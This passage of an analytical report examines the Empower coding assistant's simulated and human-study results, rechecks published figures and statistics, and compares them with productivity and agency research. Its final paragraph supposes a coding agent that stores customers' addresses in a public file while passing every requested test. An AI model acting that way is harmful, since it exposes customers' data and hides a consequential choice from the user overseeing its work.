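| Untrained, 10-token cap | 9.0% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Untrained, no cap | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.6% |

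With Llama as the programmer, it was:

| Version of the assistant | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 21.8% | 28.2% | 24.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 tokens | 16.7% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 tokens | 15.2% | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 1–30 tokens | 15.6% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Untrained, 10-token cap | 19.8% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Untrained, no cap | 18.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |

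Empower comes first in all six columns. In five of them, its lead over the best alternative is between 2.8 and 4.9 standard errors, too large to put down to chance. The exception is Qwen3-8B with Llama as the programmer, where a 10-token cap on the untrained model does almost as well, and the lead is only 0.7 standard errors. (These figures are this report's own and treat the scores as independent. A comparison problem by problem would be more precise, because every assistant faced the same problems.)

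Fine-tuning without the stopping rule doesn't seem to help. The fixed-length assistants score about the same as the untrained ones with Gemma and mostly lower with Llama, where Llama-3.1-8B drops from 17.0% to about 10%. This is probably because an assistant trained to write 20 tokens has to continue past the point where the right code depends on a problem it can't see. Empower's assistant learned from the same programs, so its lead over these versions is good evidence that the choice of stopping point matters.

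The number of problems is less certain than it looks. Ellis and colleagues give it as 554, but 18 of the 33 pass rates in their tables can't come from 554 problems attempted once each. For example, 98 correct programs would be 17.7% and 99 would be 17.9%, and no whole number gives 17.8%. With 454 problems, 32 of the 33 rates work out, and the published standard errors fit as well. The stated number is therefore probably a typing error. It makes no difference to the ranking. (This check is this report's own.)

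### Accepted more often, correct less often

Gemma accepted 63–67% of Empower's suggestions, a higher share than from any other version. Llama accepted only 32–49% of them, compared with 54–60% of those from the untrained assistant with the 10-token cap. Yet Llama solved more problems with Empower. Ellis and colleagues explain that short suggestions are easier to accept but not necessarily correct. A capped suggestion can also be harmless but nearly useless, such as half a line the programmer was about to type anyway.

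Empower has the highest discounted pass rate in every column too. With Llama as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, it scores 0.208, compared with 0.134 for the best alternative. One might conclude that Empower saves the programmer effort, but the scores don't support that. Dividing the discounted pass rate by pass@1 leaves the average effort factor for correct programs only, and a higher factor means less reading and writing:

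| Programmer | Empower | Untrained, 10-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.85–0.88 | about 0.89 |
| Llama | 0.74–0.81 | 0.81–0.82 |

By this measure, a correct program took slightly more work with Empower than with the capped assistant. Empower's higher discounted pass rate therefore comes from solving more problems, and the discount works against it. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Empower, because the extra problems it solved may have needed longer programs. Comparing only the problems that the programmer solved with both assistants would settle this. (The division is this report's own.)

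### Where the 192% comes from

In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, Ellis and colleagues say that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. They repeat the figure on their project page. A rise of 192% would mean almost three times as many solved problems. The tables show the following gains over the assistant fine-tuned on 20 tokens (this report's calculation):

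| Programmer | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 107% | 151% | 93% |
| Llama | 31% | 191% | 72% |

Only one of the six gains is close to 192%. The gains average 117% with Gemma, 98% with Llama and 107% overall. The average isn't 192% with the 10-token or random-length version as the baseline either.

The figure may be a ratio reported as an increase. Across the six cases, Empower's pass rate is on average 207% of the baseline's, and dividing Empower's average pass rate by the baseline's gives 195%. Both are close to the figure but neither matches it exactly, so this is a guess.

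The choice of baseline also makes Empower's gains look larger. With Llama as the programmer, fine-tuning on 20 tokens made every assistant worse than leaving it untrained. Against the best alternative in each column, Empower's gains are still substantial, ranging from 10% to 151% and averaging 69%.

In the abstract of the 2026 ICML version, Ellis and colleagues leave out the 192% figure and don't mention the simulated programmer. They rely on the study with people as evidence instead.

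### How well would the programmer do alone?

Ellis and colleagues report no run without an assistant, so their tables show which assistant is best but not whether any of them helps. If Gemma could solve 5% of the problems alone under the same rules, all five versions would be helping. If it could solve 25%, all five would be making it worse, and Empower would merely be doing the least damage. (Both percentages are hypothetical.)

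The second possibility is serious because the assistant in these tests is a smaller model than the programmer and doesn't know what the problem is. It can save a human expert some typing, but a language model doesn't get tired of typing, and pass@1 doesn't measure saved effort. So it isn't obvious how such an assistant would help a larger model write a correct program. It could help the programmer finish while writing no more than 500 tokens itself, or it could set up a sensible structure early on. But it could easily do harm by suggesting a bug that the programmer accepts and can't remove.

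The scores for Llama-3.1-8B point towards harm from at least some of the assistants. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, pass@1 is 28.2% with Empower and 9.7% with the version fine-tuned on 20 tokens. A rejected suggestion leaves the program as it was, so the difference has to come mainly from the suggestions that the programmer accepted. Either Empower's suggestions tripled the success rate of a much larger model, or the other assistant's suggestions lowered it. The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gap, but only a run without an assistant could confirm it. (This inference is this report's own.)

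Gemma's published LiveCodeBench score can't replace that run, because in an ordinary test the model writes its whole program in one go. In the simulation, it has to stop every 10 tokens, can't exceed 500, and alternates between writing code and reviewing the assistant's suggestions. The published score may also cover problems from a different release. A fairer control would keep the same rules but use an assistant that never suggests anything. A second control could have the programmer review its own code each round, since writing a review might itself improve the code it writes next.

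### Success without a measure of influence

None of the three metrics measures the programmer's influence, which is what Empower is meant to increase. A high pass rate doesn't imply that the programmer had much influence. If the assistant were a stronger model that could read the problem statement and write the entire solution, pass@1 could be close to 100% even though the programmer only accepted the code and contributed nothing to it.

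Influence would be fairly easy to measure here. Because text can only grow in these sessions, the programmer's influence over it equals the unpredictability of what the programmer writes. Researchers could calculate how surprising the programmer's tokens in each session are to a model that doesn't know the problem. If Empower works as intended, the surprise per round should be higher than with the other assistants, because the programmer would write fewer of the obvious parts.

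That would still leave open whether the programmer's choices affect what the program does. To find out, researchers could start two sessions from the same few lines, such as code that reads a list of numbers, and give the programmer a different problem in each. They could then run both finished programs on the same inputs. An assistant that leaves the programmer in control should end up with programs that behave differently, while one that imposes its own guess would tend to produce similar programs in both sessions. (Both tests are this report's own suggestions.)

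Competition problems can also show only some of the benefits of influence. The problem statement fixes what the program must do, and the tests check nothing else. Ellis and colleagues note that real code often differs in style and difficulty, and predicting it may require a more robust scoring model. Writing real code also involves choices that no test case settles, such as which features to include or how to organise a program that other people will have to change. Leaving those choices to the programmer would not raise an assistant's score on LiveCodeBench.

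## Testing Empower with 18 programmers

Ellis and colleagues also tested Empower with 18 people, who wrote short Python programs in an editor that logged what they typed and which suggestions they accepted. The study was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the researchers knew during a session which assistant was which.

### One problem, three attempts

Each participant got one of two problems at random. In Lava Trap, a player walks around a square grid, and the program prints the player's position after each command, or "Game Over" if the player steps into lava. In Special Keyboard, the program works out what someone has typed on a keyboard with three unusual keys. One switches capital letters on and off, another doubles every consonant, and the third drops everything except digits and the first decimal point. Starter code read the input. Participants could run test cases and consult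 the official Python documentation, but no other online resources.

The programmers first worked alone on a problem for up to 25 minutes. They then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with one assistant, wrote notes on it, and repeated this with the other. Ellis and colleagues randomised the order of the assistants.

By the time anyone saw a suggestion, they had already spent up to 25 minutes on the problem. Someone who has just solved Special Keyboard knows how she wants to keep track of the three keys, so a suggestion that does it differently is simply in her way. A programmer seeing the problem for the first time might have welcomed the same suggestion as an idea. The design therefore probably favours an assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer. (This inference is this report's own.)

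Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained with Empower at the looser threshold, η = 4. The other was untrained and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Ellis and colleagues chose these two because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer them, which makes the comparison fair to the untrained assistant.

### What the participants preferred

At the end, participants ranked the two assistants on three questions. The two-sided p-values are this report's own calculation.

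| Question | Ranked Empower first | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you most enjoy using in practice? | 14 of 18 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| Which made more relevant suggestions? | 11 of 18 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Whose work did you have to delete less often? | 17 of 18 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |

A p-value here is the chance of a split at least this uneven if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. The published values match a one-sided test, which counts only splits that favour Empower. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits the other way, and is the usual choice when either assistant could have won.

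The main preference is significant on both tests, but not by much. If one of the 14 had chosen the other assistant, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.096. The 95% confidence interval for the share of programmers who would prefer Empower runs from 52% to 94%, so the true figure could be a bare majority or nearly everyone. (These figures are this report's own.)

The form didn't allow ties, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. It also had no question about whether people would rather have no assistant, although everyone had just worked without one. A participant who found both assistants annoying still had to name one as more enjoyable.

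Empower did least well on the question about relevance and best on the question about deleting. People may therefore have liked it more for how little trouble its suggestions caused than for their quality. Ellis and colleagues explain the result similarly, describing both assistants as tending to give relevant suggestions and Empower as "more judicious" because it made fewer of them.

### Fewer and shorter suggestions

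The editor's logs show how differently the two assistants behaved:

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Accepted suggestions per person (this report's arithmetic) | about 17 | about 21 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

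The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, but people accepted fewer suggestions in total because it made 38% fewer. Empower also showed people less text, about 9,100 characters each, compared with 27,400 for the untrained assistant. These figures are the number of suggestions multiplied by their average length.

People deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower than with the untrained assistant (p = 0.012). This doesn't necessarily mean Empower's suggestions were better, because they were also 47% shorter, so there was less to delete. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the untrained assistant. They would have kept about 570 characters from Empower and 1,430 from the untrained assistant.

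Those last figures are only a rough guide, because people may have accepted mostly short suggestions, and Ellis and colleagues don't report the length of accepted suggestions separately. Keeping more text isn't always better either, since a long-winded program can pass the same tests as a short one. But the published averages don't establish that Empower's accepted code survived better, character for character. (The calculations in this part are this report's own.)

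### How certain is the difference in acceptance?

Ellis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0002 for the difference in acceptance rates, which looks far stronger than the 0.015 for enjoyment. The paper doesn't describe the test, but pooling the roughly 9,700 suggestions from all participants and treating each as independent gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00016, which rounds to the published figure.

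Suggestions aren't independent, because the same 18 people made all the decisions. Some people accept suggestions readily and others hardly ever do, and a pooled rate can change just because the assistants made different numbers of suggestions to different people. Here is an example with two programmers who have no preference between the assistants:

| Programmer | Accepts from either assistant | Suggestions from Empower | Suggestions from the other |
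|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 300 | 250 |
| Second | 2% | 200 | 350 |

The pooled acceptance rate is 8.0% for Empower and 6.2% for the other assistant, almost exactly the published gap, although neither programmer treats the two differently. A sounder test would calculate two rates for each person and compare the 18 pairs. The result might still be significant, but nobody can tell from the published averages. (The reconstruction and the example are this report's own.)

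Both rates are also much lower than in the simulated tests, where the two simulated programmers accepted 32% and 67% of the suggestions from Empower's version of the same small Llama model. Those tests used a stricter threshold, and their prompts encouraged the simulated programmers to accept, whereas real people turn down most suggestions by continuing to type.

Low acceptance rates are normal for real programmers. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 243 programmers, mostly computer-science students, who worked with various language models or with none. Those who received automatic completions accepted 11.3% of them on average, so the simulated acceptance rates are a poor guide to how often people accept suggestions.

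### What else could explain the preference

The assistants differed in at least three ways besides Empower's rule for where to stop:

- **Training.** Empower had trained on thousands of solutions to programming-contest problems, and the study's two problems are of a similar kind. The other assistant had no such training.
- **Length.** Empower's suggestions were about half as long. The untrained assistant's averaged 82 characters, or about four per token if they all used the full 20 tokens. That is a plausible figure for code, so many of them probably ran to the cap and stopped wherever it fell.
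- **Interruptions.** If people used the full 15 minutes, a new suggestion appeared every 2.7 seconds with the untrained assistant and every 4.3 seconds with Empower. (The inference about the cap and the timings are this report's own.)

How often an assistant interrupts may matter a great deal. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, a completion appeared only when the programmer paused for more than two seconds or pressed a key to ask for one. By this report's estimate, completions appeared roughly every 30 to 40 seconds. Participants still said they could disrupt their train of thought, and one of the most common requests was to see them less often. Programmers would probably prefer almost any assistant that interrupted less to one that made a suggestion every three seconds.

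The same study offers some support for Empower's design, though. Participants also complained about fragments, such as half-finished function definitions, and about large blocks that strayed from the task. Mozannar and colleagues had randomly set each suggestion's maximum length between 10 and 120 tokens, and they recommended adapting the length to the code. Empower does this, and its suggestions were shorter and less frequent than the alternative's.

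Waiting until the programmer asks may be a simpler way to reduce interruptions. Mozannar and colleagues found that people were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested, a much larger difference than the 31% between Empower and the assistant it was compared with. Part of this must be because people ask when they already expect help to be useful. Still, an assistant that waits lets the programmer decide when it should help, and it doesn't need to estimate uncertainty.

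Separating these explanations would take more comparisons. One could use a version fine-tuned on the next 10 tokens of the same programs. This would control for training and roughly for length, since Empower's suggestions were about 11 tokens long if its tokens were of similar size. Empower solved more problems than this version in the simulated tests, but the study with people did not include this version. A second comparison could show the untrained assistant's suggestions only as often as Empower's. If people still preferred Empower to both, the most likely reason would be its rule for where to stop.

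### Liking an assistant and working faster with it

Ellis and colleagues don't report how many participants solved their problem, how long they took or how good their code was. They could have counted the correct solutions from the files participants uploaded, because both problems came with test cases. The published results therefore cover preference and behaviour in the editor, and other research gives reasons not to treat these as measures of productivity.

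Mozannar and colleagues measured both how quickly programmers finished tasks and how often they accepted completions. Programmers without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. Yet people accepted only 5% of the larger model's completions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's, and rated the larger model as less helpful. The time saved with the larger model (p = 0.12) and the difference in acceptance (p = 0.19) could both be due to chance. The chat versions give firmer evidence on speed. Programmers were 22.8% faster with the larger chat model than with the smaller one (confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but they didn't copy code from its answers any more often.

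Whether accepted code stayed in the program was a better guide. Mozannar and colleagues checked each accepted completion after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and more of the larger model's completions were still unchanged. Ellis and colleagues counted deleted characters, which partly measures the same thing. They could probably also use their logs to calculate the share of accepted suggestions that survived, which would depend less on length than a raw count of deletions.

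A trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a larger gap between how people feel about an assistant and what it does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools on each one. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

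Even so, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the main AI code editor in the trial, after the trial ended. Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers did so only because they misjudged their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. People may reasonably accept slower work if it is less tiring, so the preference for Empower could reflect a real benefit even if Empower saved no time.

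The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to later ones. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 developers to work on more than 800 tasks under similar rules. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more).

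METR considers these estimates unreliable, in large part because many developers didn't want to work without AI. More developers refused to take part for this reason, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI may help most, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people.

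Asking people how much faster they work doesn't avoid this problem. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR expected a gap because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that adds little to a project. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

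For a tool like Empower, a short laboratory study avoids some of these difficulties. METR lists fixed tasks and short, intensive experiments among its options for future research. Ellis and colleagues' sessions already had both, along with a timer and tests. Few programmers would refuse to work for 25 minutes without AI. A study of speed would need a new problem for each session, because people solve a problem faster the second time. The period without an assistant would also have to come first for some people and last for others.

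Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) reported in *CollabLLM* that, in a study with 201 people, a language model trained for collaboration raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. These results can't be compared with Empower's because the tasks and assistants were different, but measuring both satisfaction and time makes it easier to judge whether people liked the assistant because it saved them time.

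### Did people stay in control?

The study also didn't measure whether Empower increased the programmers' influence, which is its purpose. The questionnaire had no question about control, unlike the one Du and colleagues gave to people playing Lunar Lander. In their lay summary, Ellis and colleagues interpret the preference to mean that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. The results fit that interpretation, but they also fit a preference for fewer interruptions.

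Researchers have begun to build tests of whether an assistant supports people's control over their lives. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". This is close to the idea behind empowerment, which they cite as related. Their benchmark doesn't calculate information between actions and outcomes, however. It scores 25 language models on six behaviours:

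- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

For each behaviour, language models write the users' messages and grade the answers. Each answer starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. In the learning tests, for instance, a student asks for help without wanting to be told the answer. A model loses 7 points for giving the full solution and 4 for asking no guiding questions. Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for agency overall. Anthropic's models scored highest across the six behaviours overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a total score doesn't show how much a model's results can vary between behaviours.

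Empower would get a mixed result on such a test. It stops where the programmer's next step is uncertain, which resembles leaving decisions to the user. But Ellis and colleagues designed it to avoid interrupting people with questions, and Sturgeon and colleagues count asking questions as support for agency. Sturgeon's group acknowledges that an experienced user may prefer an assistant that makes a sensible assumption and proceeds. The two approaches therefore differ on what a helpful assistant should do when unsure, and a higher score on the benchmark wouldn't prove that a programmer had more influence.

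The benchmark also grades single answers to simulated users and does not measure what anyone does next. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating it as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. They recommend randomised trials to find out how such behaviours affect real people.

A trial for coding assistants could start by giving people a task with real choices in it, such as designing a small game. Lava Trap and Special Keyboard leave few, because the tests fix what the program must do. Before starting, each person could write down the features they care about most. Afterwards, someone who didn't know which assistant they had used could check how many of those features were in the finished game. A person might drop a feature because they had changed their mind, so the researchers would also have to ask why. Together with a question about how much control people felt they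 had, this would come much closer to measuring influence than an acceptance rate does. (This design is this report's own suggestion.)

### From completing lines to running agents

Many programmers in 2026 have switched from mainly using assistants that complete a line or two to giving tasks to *coding agents*. These programs can edit many files, run commands and tests, and correct their own mistakes before anyone looks at the result. In METR's survey, half of the respondents regularly used one such agent, Claude Code.

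Epoch AI, a research institute, has studied how much work this can involve, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to the code without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours. These times are estimated rather than measured, and OpenAI's engineers may use agents more heavily than most. Even so, work on this scale is very different from accepting 17 suggestions in a quarter of an hour.

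Empower's threshold can't simply carry over to an agent. It limits the total surprise of a suggestion to 4 bits. If each token of code carries 0.2 bits on average, an agent would use that up after 20 tokens, and it may write thousands before its user checks on it. A much higher threshold would let the agent make many of the choices that the rule is meant to leave to the programmer. One could instead apply a threshold to each decision separately, such as which database to use. But someone would have to divide the work into decisions, and a predictable decision can still be an important one. (The figures are this report's own.)

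Stopping also causes more delay with an agent than with a line-completion assistant. When a line-completion assistant stays silent, a programmer who is already typing loses almost nothing, because she just writes the next word herself. When an agent stops, the task is on hold until she comes back. Some developers in METR's follow-up worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. If an agent stops at five uncertain points and its user takes ten minutes to notice each time, the task takes 50 minutes longer. It might be better for the agent to ask about the main choices before it starts, or to make a provisional choice and mark it clearly for review.

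A person using an agent influences the code mostly through her instructions and her review of the result. A single sentence can determine thousands of lines of code, so if the agent follows it, she may have more influence than someone who types every line. But she may never notice the choices the agent makes about things she didn't mention. For instance, an agent could store customers' addresses in a public file and still pass every test she had asked for. Counting accepted suggestions or deleted characters would reveal little about such a choice, since she might approve the whole change at once.
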